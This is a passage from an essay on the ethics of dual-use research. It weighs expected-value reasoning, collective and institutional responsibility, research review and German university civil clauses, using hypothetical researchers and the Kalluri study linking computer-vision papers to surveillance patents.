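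This advice depends heavily on the estimated chance of an attack. In expectation, the vaccine saves 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500 lives and an attack with probability *p* takes 100,000 × *p*, so the two are equal when *p* is 0.025. A scientist should therefore abandon the project if she puts the chance of an attack at 3 per cent but go ahead if she puts it at 2 per cent, though hardly anyone could tell these two probabilities apart.

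The example also assumes that the vaccine would not reduce deaths in the attack, although it targets the same virus. If it halved the death toll, expected deaths from the attack would fall to 1,250. The advice would stay the same, but the break-even point would change.

Not doing research can also be dangerous. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health, Selgelid (2016) imagines a 10 per cent chance that bird flu will naturally develop into a pandemic that kills 100 million people. Without the research, the expected toll is 10 million deaths. The research has a 50 per cent chance of producing measures that would cut the toll of a natural pandemic to 40 million. But it also adds a 1 per cent chance that an accident or an attack will start a similar pandemic, and a 0.1 per cent chance that one will release a worse strain, which could kill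 as many as 2.5 billion people. The expected toll with the research is 9.66 million, so the research should go ahead. A small change in the estimates would reverse this advice too. If the chance of releasing the worse strain were 0.12 per cent, the expected toll with the research would be slightly more than 10 million.

Real cases have many more possible outcomes, and somebody else may do the work anyway, so the researcher usually has to compare one gamble with another. Thomas Douglas thinks this makes the calculation harder but raises no problem of principle. He finds the procedure attractive for three reasons. It fits the common-sense idea that people should weigh the upsides and downsides of a choice. It agrees with some forms of consequentialism, the theory that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Companies and governments have also long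 used similar methods to choose between power stations or mining projects.

### Whether anyone can supply the numbers

The first objection is that no adequate scale exists for measuring the value of each state. The procedure needs a cardinal scale, on which the difference between 10 and 20 represents the same value as the difference between 110 and 120. Some economists have denied that anyone can compare different people's wellbeing on such a scale. Even if someone could, the total would not show how fairly the wellbeing was distributed. Selgelid argues that research is harder to justify when its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit from it. In Ines's case, hikers receive most of the benefit and demonstrators bear most of the risk.

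Thomas Douglas answers that an imperfect scale is still useful. The flu scientist could count quality-adjusted life-years, a measure from health economics in which a year of illness counts for less than a year of good health. This would capture sickness as well as death, but would omit the privacy people lose when governments tighten security after an attack. She could use the result as a guide and depart from it when something it omits is important enough. This approach is reasonable for a vaccine, where health is most of what matters. It is less helpful for Ines, because the main harms she must consider are fear, imprisonment and the loss of political freedom, which this scale leaves out.

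A second objection is that the probabilities are often little more than guesses. Even estimates of laboratory accidents differ widely, although accidents should be easier to predict than misuse because there are records of past ones. Selgelid describes a dispute in which two critics of the bird-flu research, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent for each year that a laboratory does such work. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had made one of the viruses, started with the same American records of laboratory infections but concluded in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that an infection at his own laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

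The two sides therefore differed by a factor of more than a million. Most of the difference comes from the precautions at Fouchier's laboratory, such as airtight cabinets, vaccination and quarantine. He had no measurements of how much the cabinets, training and protective equipment reduced the risk, and assumed that together they made an infection at least ten times less likely. A later official assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced a narrower range, though the top was still 50 times the bottom. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in such American research would cause a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent, and judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk.

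Analysts can reduce the guesswork by dividing an attack into stages. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model with six parameters and bases its estimates on past attacks, a survey of forecasts and interviews with experts. Estimating each stage separately makes it easier to see where people disagree, but an error in any estimate still affects the final figure.

Thomas Douglas gives the same answer to this objection as to the first. People should make the best estimates they can, treat the result as an imperfect indicator, and sometimes prefer an option whose effects are more certain. This answer is correct but incomplete, because an indicator is useful only if most of the plausible estimates support the same decision. If experts think that the chance of an attack is somewhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the flu calculation doesn't show whether the project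 should go ahead, since the break-even point of 2.5 per cent lies well inside that range. The calculation does show that people need to investigate the chance of an attack. If that chance is 5 per cent, even a vaccine that was certain to work would only bring the project to break-even, so there is little point in arguing about whether the vaccine's chance of success is 40 or 60 per cent.

### Whether people should do the calculation themselves

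The third objection is that people's judgments of benefits and harms are biased. People exaggerate the probability of events they can easily picture, give too much weight to outcomes that affect themselves, and are often insensitive to the difference between harm to thousands and harm to millions. Thomas Douglas replies that experts who rely on intuition are biased too, and that writing down the numbers may make biases easier to notice. If people are known to underestimate the chance of a disaster, the procedure could give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

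The fourth objection is that the procedure takes too much time, money and expertise. People could spend these on other things, which might do more good than a better decision would. Thomas Douglas suggests that scientists could follow a simple rule, such as ignoring the risk of misuse unless there is a clear and present danger, and keep the full calculation for hard cases. A committee of experts might also be able to do the calculation with fewer resources than each scientist would need alone.

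His suggested rule has a weakness, because small risks add up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) notes that the chance of a laboratory accident starting a pandemic is probably low at any one site in any one year, but much higher across many sites and years. The same is true of misuse. If a thousand projects each independently have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent, even though every researcher could truthfully call the danger from her own project remote.

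The objections about bias and demandingness concern how people should make decisions, and they leave open what makes a decision right. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. For example, the best speed to drive at any moment depends on the traffic, the weather, the driver's reactions and the urgency of the journey. A driver who kept trying to work it out would be dangerous. She does better to obey the speed limit and slow down in fog, though the best speed is still the standard for judging how good the limit is.

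Thomas Douglas argues that the right response to a dual-use problem might always be the one with the highest expected value, even if researchers should rarely calculate expected value themselves. People could use the criterion to compare rules, committees and other decision methods, and prefer the one that comes closest to recommending the right acts without being too burdensome.

There is good reason to think that separate calculations by individual researchers would perform badly, even if everyone were honest and unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates its value and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking that a harmful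 action is good, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* people will act is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In one of their examples, a single person would make this mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them makes it is about half. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, so the problem gets worse as more people are able to act.

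Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should share information, hold a vote, or act only if their estimate is well above zero. They acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have outvoted. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War. Even so, if three other groups have developed a method like Ines's and kept it private, she should take their silence as some evidence that she is being too optimistic.

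### Whether the highest expected value is always right

The two remaining objections are to the criterion itself. One is that it ignores risk. Suppose a finding has a 50 per cent chance of a good use worth 100 and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of a bad use worth −100. Publishing it has an expected value of 0, the same as withholding it, but carries a 25 per cent chance of a net result of −100. Many people would think it better to withhold the finding.

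Selgelid illustrates the objection with a bet on a die. The player loses $100,000 if it lands on six and wins $20,001 if it lands on any other number. The expected value is a gain of 83 cents, but a person who would have to sell her house to pay the loss would be foolish to play. He also considers maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would forbid the bet, and it would forbid the flu research in his example because of the possible 2.5 billion deaths. But maximin is too cautious as a general rule because it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is and how much good the person gives up to avoid it. He concludes that people can reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept, and that public policy in a democracy should arguably reflect citizens' attitudes.

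The other objection is that the criterion ignores how a person is connected to an outcome. The flu scientist would not carry out the attack or intend it, and it would happen only if someone else chose to do wrong. People who accept the doctrine of double effect, or who think that an intervening agent reduces a researcher's responsibility, will want to give the 100,000 deaths less weight than the criterion does.

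Thomas Douglas suggests that expected value could still serve as a starting point. Everyone should agree that what might happen, how likely it is and how good or bad it would be all matter. Those who think something else matters can add it as a further weight, if they can justify it. For instance, if the flu scientist counted deaths from another person's crime at half their normal weight, the project would exactly break even. By stating the weight, she has to be clear about how much she thinks the other person's choice excuses her.

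Because the weights are flexible, a defender of the straight rule could give unintended harms zero weight, and Forge could give no weight to any benefit except the prevention of harm. The approach then becomes mainly a way of stating moral disagreements precisely and no longer settles them. Thomas Douglas himself says that the approach he ends up defending bears little resemblance to the original procedure.

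### Who gains power over whom

Multiplying the size of each benefit and harm by its likelihood can also hide how the benefits and harms come about. Evans (2015) argues in *Dual-use decision making* that the usual calculation leaves out two social aspects of technology, which he calls relational and positional.

A use is relational when it depends on many people doing their part. For a study of a virus to save lives, companies have to develop and make a vaccine, regulators have to check it, and health services have to deliver it, sometimes in countries with few clinics. If one of them fails, people may never benefit. International Security's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* supports the general point for harms, finding that many assessments of terrorist threats concentrate on narrow technical details and neglect broader social factors.

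A good is positional when its value to one person depends on someone else lacking something. Evans gives the example of security against disease, which depends partly on would-be terrorists lacking the means to cause mass harm.

Both ideas apply to surveillance tools, which he doesn't discuss. Ines's code will find hikers only where a rescue service has drones, trained pilots and a way to reach the people it finds. A police force in a large city may already have officers, cells and thousands of cameras. The same free download could therefore be far more useful to an authoritarian government than to a poor mountain district.

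The power a government gains from surveillance also depends on seeing more of its opponents than they can see of it. Giving everyone the code doesn't correct this imbalance, and can make it worse, because demonstrators have no network of cameras to watch the police with.

Someone who favours weighing could reply that all this belongs in the calculation. That works for the relational point, since a missing helicopter lowers the probability that the code will save a life. It is less convincing for the positional point. Suppose Ines measures harm by the number of wrongful arrests. If people become so afraid of the cameras that they stop demonstrating, the arrests will stop too, and she will record no harm just when the government's control is greatest. She would need to value the loss of power directly, and there is no agreed scale for that. Evans means his account to supplement the weighing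 of benefits and harms.

### How Ines and Paul would weigh their choices

Ines has at least three options. She can publish her code openly, give it only to rescue services, or withhold it. Suppose that open publication would save 20 hikers, each with 40 more years to live, or 800 years of life in total. Restricted release would save 18 hikers, or 720 years. Suppose also that a repressive government would use the code, if it obtained it, to imprison 1,000 more demonstrators for two years each. Ines counts a year in prison as equal to half a year of life lost, so she would consider this misuse as bad as losing 1,000 years of life. She puts the probability of misuse at 10 per cent if she publishes openly and 1 per cent if she restricts the code.

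Open publication has an expected value of 800 − 100 = 700, restricted release has 720 − 10 = 710, and withholding the code has 0. She should therefore restrict the code, but the margin is small. If the chance of misuse after open publication were 8 per cent, publishing openly would be better. The case against withholding the code is much more secure, because open publication would still be better than withholding it unless the chance of misuse were above 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they omit the positional harm to people who never go to prison. If that harm is large, it strengthens the case for restricting the code.

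If Ines weighs the options carefully and publishes openly, and arrests follow, most supporters of weighing would say she acted rightly, because they judge an act by its foreseeable or likely consequences. Some consequentialists judge acts by their actual consequences and would say she acted wrongly, though they might not blame her. Unlike Forge, supporters of weighing would criticise her if she withheld the code out of excessive caution. They would also let her include harmless benefits in her assessment, such as helping film studios count extras.

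Paul's choice about how long to keep the journey records is easier. Keeping them longer than the refunds require increases the risk of misuse without helping any passengers. There is no trade-off, so this isn't a dual-use problem in Thomas Douglas's sense, and Paul doesn't need precise probabilities to see that he should delete the records.

The request to search for fare-dodgers is harder. The search would bring the city some money and do little direct harm, so a quick calculation would favour it. The later request from the police might pass the same test, and so might the one after that. Weighing each step separately could therefore justify every stage of function creep. To apply the procedure properly, Paul also has to count the increased chance that the first search will lead to the database being used to follow people around the city. Suppose he values the fare money at 10 and that outcome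 at −1,000. If the search raises the probability of that outcome by even 2 percentage points, the expected harm is 20 and he should refuse.

After leaving his job, he still has to weigh the expected benefits and harms of staying silent against those of warning the city council. Even a small chance that the council would act on a warning is probably worth the trouble of giving one.

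## The view that responsibility is shared and needs institutions

Paul's warning will do little good unless someone at the city council has the job of acting on it. The straight rule, Forge's wide view and the weighing of expected value all concern what one person should do. Other writers think it is a mistake to focus on the individual researcher, because she rarely controls how her results are used and falls behind her competitors if she alone holds back. In a post for Impact Ethics, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones suggests asking who is in a position to notice a risk, and what they can or will do about it. The answer usually includes universities, funders, journals, companies and governments.

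### Miller on collective responsibility

Seumas Miller (not the Miller who criticised Pitt) develops this view in *Moral Responsibility, Collective-Action Problems and the Dual-Use Dilemma in Science and Technology*, a chapter in the same volume as Forge's. His "no means to harm" principle resembles Forge's means principle but is narrower. It forbids foreseeably giving others the means to intentionally do great harm, on the assumption that they would do so given the chance. Other considerations can override it. For example, a government may arm the police so that they can defend people.

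Miller thinks this principle applies to groups as well as individuals, because science is a joint activity. People act jointly when each contributes to an end that nobody could achieve alone, on condition that the others do their part. Hundreds of scientists mapped the human genome in this way. Even someone who works alone needs others to replicate her experiments before anyone can rely on the results. Miller argues that if scientists produce knowledge together, they should also work together to prevent its misuse.

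He distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. People have natural responsibility for what they do intentionally and under their own control. They have institutional responsibility for the tasks of their role, so a laboratory assistant who is supposed to clean the test tubes is responsible for cleaning them even if he never does. Either kind becomes moral responsibility when the action, or a foreseeable outcome of it, matters morally. People who meet these conditions together are jointly responsible.

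People who share responsibility for an outcome can each be fully responsible for it. If five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies, each is fully responsible for his death, although no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. But one scientist among the many who worked on the human genome bears only a minimal share of responsibility for what follows from that work. Miller also accepts that an intervening agent can reduce a whole group's responsibility without removing it. He thinks that in many dual-use cases the group is responsible only for failing to take adequate precautions.

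This describes Ines's situation quite well. Her students helped write the code, a funder paid for it, her university employed her, and a conference published the paper. Although none of them arrested a demonstrator, any of them could have asked what else the code could be used for.

### Why conscientious researchers may still be careless

Miller's other reason for wanting institutions is that researchers compete. A collective-action problem arises when each member of a group does better by acting in a way that leaves the whole group worse off. Suppose Ines and a rival laboratory are about to publish similar methods. Each can publish at once or first spend six months checking for possible misuse. If they publish at the same time, each gets credit worth 5. If only one of them checks, the other publishes first and gets 8, leaving 2 for the laboratory that waited. Both also care about misuse,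 and every unchecked publication costs each of them 2. The results for Ines are:

| | Rival checks | Rival publishes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ines checks | 5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Ines publishes at once | 8 − 2 = 6 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Ines does better by publishing at once, whatever her rival does. The rival can reason the same way, so each ends up with 1 when each could have had 5. Appealing to their consciences achieves little, since both already care about misuse. But if a funder imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who publishes without checking, the payoffs for doing so fall from 6 to 4 and from 1 to −1. Each then does better by checking, whatever the other does.

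Miller finds competitive pressure at three levels. A company may run a risky experiment because it expects a less scrupulous competitor to do so, and its scientists, as employees, may have no say in the decision. University researchers compete for status and grants. Governments compete for economic and military advantage, and no enforceable international law restrains them.

Competition between governments complicates Miller's own remedy. A national funder can stop two laboratories in the same country from racing each other, but its government may not want it to if foreign laboratories would then get ahead. Miller concedes that governments may not regulate their own researchers adequately.

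Miller also describes a problem of free riding. Defenders of open science argue that researchers who share their results will always stay ahead of secretive weapons-makers. He replies that a secretive group can read everything the open researchers publish, add its own work and share nothing, and so may overtake them.

### Who should assess the risks

Ori Lev and Arnon Keren reach a similar conclusion by considering the limits of scientists' judgement. In *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (Research Ethics, 2025), they examine what they call the maximalist claim, that scientists alone are responsible for addressing the risks of misuse because they are well placed to judge those risks.

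Lev and Keren first reject the idea that science is so valuable that scientists should spend no time on misuse, because the benefits of research do not always outweigh the risks and somebody has to consider both. They then examine two ways scientists could do this alone. Scientists could follow the precautionary principle, which calls for protective action against serious harm even when the evidence is uncertain, but Lev and Keren think it gives them too little guidance. Scientists could also weigh risks against benefits, but their biases and limited knowledge make mistakes likely. Lev and Keren therefore want scientists to share the task with people who can produce a more complete and less biased analysis.

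Fouchier's very low estimate of the danger from his own laboratory shows why a second opinion might be useful. But the argument depends on finding less biased assessors. A university that earns money from a project has a reason to approve it, and a security official may overestimate threats. The case for dividing the work of assessment is strongest when the assessors' interests differ from the researcher's and from one another's.

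Sam Weiss Evans thinks a better assessor at the end of a project is not enough. His 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *When All Research Is Dual Use*, argues that American rules focus mostly on lists of known pathogens and known suspects. This leaves officials few resources for everything else, so new dangers are most likely to appear where nobody is looking. His main example is the drug-discovery company whose model designed toxic molecules. Its researchers meant well, and no list covered their software.

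If all research is dual use, a government can't deal with the problem by separating dangerous projects from safe ones. Evans concludes that it has to change the social setting in which scientists work, including their training, what funders reward and who reviews proposals. He also wants people to ask whose security and liberty an oversight system protects, and to include those whom research has often harmed. He mentions two models. One is a student competition in synthetic biology that trains 6,000 people a year to consider the social context of their designs. The other is a US government genomics institute that has added experts in security, ethics, law and social science to its review panels.

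Evans's premise raises the earlier problem again, because a category that contains everything can't help anyone choose what to examine first. He would still keep the lists, which he calls limited but essential. The sensible version of his proposal would require a little attention from every researcher and detailed review of a few projects. Ines's code would never appear on a list of pathogens, but a colleague with some training might have asked her about street cameras in the first month.

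### Reviewing dual-use research of concern

The life sciences have the most developed system for this kind of review. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) describes how it should work, using the example of an imaginary virologist who wants to study bird flu. She is trained in the risks and consults colleagues before writing her plan. A committee at her university assesses the plan with help from an outside expert. The funder then does its own review, and the journal does another before publishing the results. Supporters compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next one covers.

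Reviews have sometimes changed the course of research. After scientists made bird flu spread between ferrets, an American advisory board recommended that the papers leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The restrictions lasted only a few months, and the journals published revised papers. The US government also froze funding for such experiments until 2017.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose extending the framework to generative AI, and they rewrite the American board's seven categories of worrying biology experiments for large language models. They want developers to test models for deliberate abuse, have independent people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and publish the results alongside the model. They also recommend hidden marks that identify text as machine-made. They do not propose a ban, and they warn against filtering so strict that it impoverishes the language people read.

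They also want rules for dividing responsibility among those who choose the training data, build the model, add its safety controls, sell access to it and use it. In their view, researchers should not be liable for everything a system might do, just as parents' responsibility for their children has limits. They admit that the original framework had little lasting effect on biology. It asked scientists to consider unlikely but credible scenarios in fourteen categories of damage, in language better suited to lawyers than to people running experiments.

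Machine-learning conferences have tried a lighter method. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began asking authors to include a statement about the broader impact of their work. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist, including a question on whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. Kaffee and colleagues have drafted a dual-use checklist that language-technology conferences could add to their existing ethics questions.

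A conference, unlike a conscientious individual, can put the same questions to every competitor at once. But by the time authors submit a paper, they have finished the work and want to publish it. *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* emphasises early assessment and recommends checklists and pre-registration, which means recording a study's plan before it starts. Early review has a drawback too. Riebe and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to change, and it has become hard to change by the time they are clear. A single review, whether early or late, is therefore likely to miss something.

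### The civil clause at TU Darmstadt

Some universities, mainly in Germany and Japan, have adopted a civil clause, a voluntary commitment to avoid military research. Riebe and colleagues count 76 in Germany, where the idea spread with the peace movement of the 1980s. In 1986, computer science students at the Technical University of Darmstadt chose a baby holding an assault rifle as their mascot.

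Darmstadt first committed itself to non-military funding in 1973. Its senate adopted a full civil clause in 2012, under which research and teaching pursue only peaceful goals and serve civilian purposes. Many universities stopped at a declaration, but in 2014 Darmstadt agreed on a procedure for applying its clause.

Researchers there work through eight questions. They ask whether the project is basic research, whether its intent is peaceful and its purpose civilian. If they can't rule out a military purpose, they ask whether it goes beyond protection, supply, intelligence or immediate defence. They also ask whether the funder has military ties, whether the project could come to depend on that funder, and whether military secrecy could delay or prevent publication. If the project raises concern, the university's ethics committee votes on it and sends a recommendation to the administration.

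Riebe and colleagues, who work at Darmstadt, say the purpose is to help researchers think about their projects, not to shame them, and that civil clauses don't prevent all research with military relevance. This makes the Darmstadt clause less restrictive than its wording suggests, but it also lets a determined researcher with a sympathetic administration proceed against the committee's advice.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, critics have argued that such clauses make it harder to equip the German armed forces, and some want universities to abolish them. Others object that the clauses reduce researchers' funding and freedom, or that civilian and military knowledge cannot be separated. In July 2026, ntv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026) reported that four universities in Hesse had civil clauses and that one of them, Kassel, was considering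 a change.

Kassel's senate voted on 4 November to change the university's civil clause, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026). The old clause committed the university to exclusively peaceful goals and civilian purposes. Hog's *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* (2026) reported the day before the vote that the draft no longer explicitly ruled out military research. Instead, the draft appealed to researchers' own responsibility and encouraged them to be aware of how hard it is to separate civilian from potentially military uses. On Universität Kassel's podcast *Zivilklausel*, the engineer and senator Stephan Theobald defended the decision and spoke of academic freedom and the university's autonomy.

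Opponents had considerable support. Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release from a staff group, reports that 82 per cent of voters in a student ballot wanted to keep the clause and that hundreds of employees, including nearly 50 professors, had signed a petition. In Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the group called for an elected ethics commission whose decisions would bind the university. This would have gone further than Darmstadt's committee, which only advises.

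The Kassel draft put responsibility back on individuals, who are least able to resist when their competitors are accepting defence money. The critics of civil clauses are right that knowledge moves between civilian and military uses. Stefan Stache, a senator who opposed the change, replied that one can still distinguish research by its purpose. He is right, but the distinction helps only with projects that have a military purpose from the start. In a typical dual-use case, the researcher has a civilian purpose and someone else has a military use for the work.

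Ines could answer the Darmstadt questions honestly without raising any concern, because her purpose is to find hikers, no army pays her, and she can publish whatever she likes. The question about civilian purpose also allows for the state's legitimate use of force, so even a police project might pass as civilian. The clause covers dual use in the older sense, but her code is dangerous in the newer sense.

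### What anyone has measured

There is very little evidence about whether review prevents misuse. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* surveys published work on researchers, universities, journals, professional societies and governments, and concludes that few if any of these groups are meeting their responsibilities. Few life scientists have been trained in biosafety, and very few universities have a committee suited to assessing dual-use research. Its authors know of no study that gives a positive picture of current oversight and training, but they acknowledge that there is little research on the question.

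A survey that Riebe and colleagues cite found that 11 per cent of senior editors at engineering and technology journals had come across dual-use questions in submitted papers. The figure is hard to interpret because the other 89 per cent may have received only harmless papers or failed to notice dangerous ones. It also does not measure how often editors prevented a problem. The 76 German civil clauses and the ballot in Kassel show that many people want institutions to act, but they do not show whether the institutions succeed.

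### Whether shared responsibility leaves no one answerable

When everyone is responsible, each person can assume that someone else has checked. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* illustrates this with a second imaginary virologist, who raises worries about her experiment. Her university's committee, which lacks time and relevant training, approves it. She takes the approval as a sign that she was worrying too much, and the journal publishes her methods without comment.

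Adding reviewers gives much less protection if they relax because they trust one another. Suppose a dangerous project has to pass four independent reviews. If each review misses 30 per cent of such projects, only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent, will get past all four. If the reviewers relax and each misses 70 per cent, 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, will get through, which is only slightly better than the 30 per cent that one careful reviewer would miss.

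Miller's institutional responsibility offers a partial remedy. If a named official must assess surveillance risks, she is answerable for that task even when she neglects it, like the assistant with the dirty test tubes. Responsibility is lost much more easily when a university only tells everyone to be careful. Kolstoe (2021), in *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research*, adds that ethics committees should help to identify risky projects but should never be the only gatekeepers, because accountability lies with wider structures that reflect a society's political aspirations. This is a reasonable limit on committees, but a whole society can't be questioned or dismissed, so someone still has to answer for each decision.

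Miller says that a group may have no responsibility for a foreseeable harm if the harm is improbable, lies far in the future and involves many intervening agents. This leaves a gap, because much basic work in computing fits that description. If hundreds of groups each make image recognition slightly better, and together they make mass surveillance cheap, each group may escape responsibility under Miller's exception. Someone who accepts that nobody deserves blame for this can still want an institution to monitor the combined effect, which no single laboratory can see. Williams-Jones worries, however, that institutions sometimes use dual use to justify broad restrictions that protect the institutions more than researchers or the public.

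### Whether reviewers predict any better

Reviewers have no special gift for predicting misuse. As the dispute over the bird-flu research showed, experts can disagree enormously even about accidents.

A group can nevertheless decide better than its members would separately. With the 16 per cent error rate from Bostrom and colleagues' example, five people who can each publish alone will release something harmful about 58 per cent of the time. If the same five people vote and follow the majority, the figure falls to about 3 per cent, because three of them have to make a mistake instead of one.

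This result holds only if the errors are independent. Five image-recognition specialists who have never worked with the police will probably overlook the same things. Ines would learn more from a panel that included a civil-liberties lawyer, a mountain rescuer and someone who organises demonstrations. They may not agree on the probability of misuse, but they can point out uses she hasn't considered. The drug-discovery researchers got this kind of help only by luck.

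### Whether review reaches companies and released work

Reviewers have power when they control something the researcher needs, such as money or a place in a journal. American policy on dual-use research has tended to cover only government-funded research, and the Trump administration has rescinded the Biden administration's policy. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that private companies develop most large language models and depend little on government grants. A company can publish a model on its own website without a journal's approval. Rules in one country may not stop the same work in another.

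Law can reach further than a university committee. Riebe and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act requires testing and incident reports for some systems and provides for fines. A company can lose money and customers for breaking the law, but at most one publication for ignoring a conference's checklist. This supports the claim that responsibility needs institutions, though universities and journals may not be the most important ones.

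Review can do little about code that people have already downloaded, but an institution can still review every new use of a database like Paul's. Licences and purpose limitation are attempts to keep some control after the original work is finished.

### Ines, Paul and their institutions

On this view, the main failure in Ines's case may be that nobody asked her about surveillance. Her university had no suitable review, her funder wanted to hear only about lost hikers, and the conference accepted a single sentence on the impact of her work. All three institutions share responsibility with her for the missing precautions, and the police remain responsible for the arrests.

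Ines still has her own duties. She understands the code better than any reviewer, so she has to describe its possible uses honestly and ask for advice even if no form requires it. If a competent panel recommends giving the code only to rescue services and she posts it publicly anyway, she can't blame the system. If the panel hears everything she knows and approves open publication, its members share responsibility for that decision. Approval from a committee that knows nothing about cameras or policing would excuse her much less.

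This view suits Paul's case better than the other three. Since nobody who handles a single small request sees the whole series, the city needs an office that records every request, can refuse requests and must explain its decisions to the council. If the city never created one, its leaders are more to blame for the creep than Paul is. His part is to send the first request to someone with the authority to judge it. The office can go on refusing requests after he leaves.

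## Can researchers foresee how their work will be misused?

All four views give some weight to what Ines could have known, but they differ in what they require her to have known. She might foresee that somebody will misuse her code, how they will misuse it, or who will do it. Someone who releases a popular programming language can be sure that some criminals will write in it, but little else. A locksmith who publishes a way to open a common lock knows that the misuse will be burglary, but not who the burglars will be. The shopkeeper who heard a customer threaten his brother knew both what the crime would be and who would commit it.

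The straight rule doesn't require foresight, but its exception for known wrongdoers requires a lot of it, since Ines has to know who is asking for her help and what he plans to do. Forge's wide view, especially with Heather Douglas's limit of "specific detail", requires researchers to foresee the kind of misuse. People who weigh expected value also need to estimate its probability, which depends partly on who is likely to want the code. An institution can sometimes manage with less foresight. A funder with a thousand projects can plan for a few cases of misuse without knowing which projects they will come from, but a reviewer deciding on one paper can't.

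The most important question is therefore whether researchers can foresee what kind of misuse will occur. The largest body of evidence comes from Ines's field, computer vision, where researchers develop ways for computers to interpret images.

### Computer vision papers and surveillance patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues traced the path from computer vision research to surveillance technology. They collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 at CVPR, the field's leading conference, and the more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Nature published a later version of the study in 2025.

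The team first read 100 papers from 2010 onwards, each paired with a patent that cited it. Six people, some of them from outside computer vision, went through the text and pictures and recorded the most specific kind of human data that each technology extracted. They found the following:

| What the technology extracts data about | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35 | 27 |
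| Whole bodies | 36 | 38 |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18 | 16 |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1 | 5 |
| Unspecified "images", "objects" and the like | 9 | 13 |
| Only things that are not human | 1 | 1 |

The first four rows add up to 90 papers and 86 patents.

The collection was too large to read this closely, so the team searched the patents for 57 words and phrases that it took as signs of surveillance. Some, such as "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", suit the purpose well, but others are ordinary words such as "face", "hand", "man", "office" and "recommend". The team classed a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any one of the 57 terms, and counted a paper as "used in" surveillance if at least one such patent cited it.

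By this measure, 50 per cent of the 664 patent-cited papers from the 1990s were used in surveillance patents, compared with 79 per cent of the 2,327 from the 2010s. The number of papers used in surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of that increase came from a 3.5-fold rise in the number of papers cited by any patent. The share used in surveillance patents rose only 1.6-fold, but it is the better sign of a change in how people use the research.

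The pattern extends well beyond face recognition. In 69 per cent of subfields with at least ten papers cited by patents, most of those papers led to surveillance patents. These subfields include subjects as general as computer graphics.

Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), a press release about the Nature version, confirms the size of the collection, the fivefold rise, and the figures of 90 per cent for papers and 86 per cent for patents. The preprint had summarised the last two figures as 90 per cent overall, but the combined figure was 88. It had also described papers as "used in surveillance patents", whereas The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025) quotes the Nature version as calling them "linked to downstream surveillance-enabling patents". The new wording is more accurate, because a patent may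 cite a paper just as background, and a technology that makes surveillance possible may never be used for it.

### Whether researchers declared these uses

Kalluri and colleagues argue that nobody can dismiss their results as unforeseen dual use by bad actors. They recorded only uses that the papers and patents reported, and describe these uses as "intentionally indicated and fully anticipated by authors". If they are right, the result is damaging even under the straight rule.

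In 71 of the 100 hand-coded papers, the researchers extracted data about bodies or body parts, so it can't have surprised them that others would use their methods on people. Some explicitly mentioned surveillance, including one team that listed "people monitoring in public areas" among its applications. But a researcher can know that a method works on people without expecting the police to use it to identify demonstrators. Uses by powerful institutions, such as patrolling a border, appeared more often in the patents than in the papers.

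The computer search offers much less support, because it looked for words in the patents, not the papers. A patent shows what its inventor had in mind, typically several years after the research appeared. Kalluri and colleagues describe papers that never mention human data but led to patents for monitoring people.

They attribute this partly to obfuscating language. Researchers in the field often use "object" to include people. In one paper, the text discussed only classifying objects, but tiny print in a picture showed that these included a "person sitting", so the researchers clearly knew that their work applied to people. Still, if the field's language hides its uses, researchers haven't declared all of them, and readers have to infer what they anticipated.

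The word search probably also counts too many patents. The team tested each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. But ten patents is a small sample. If a word is misleading in one patent out of five, a sample of ten will include no misleading uses about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

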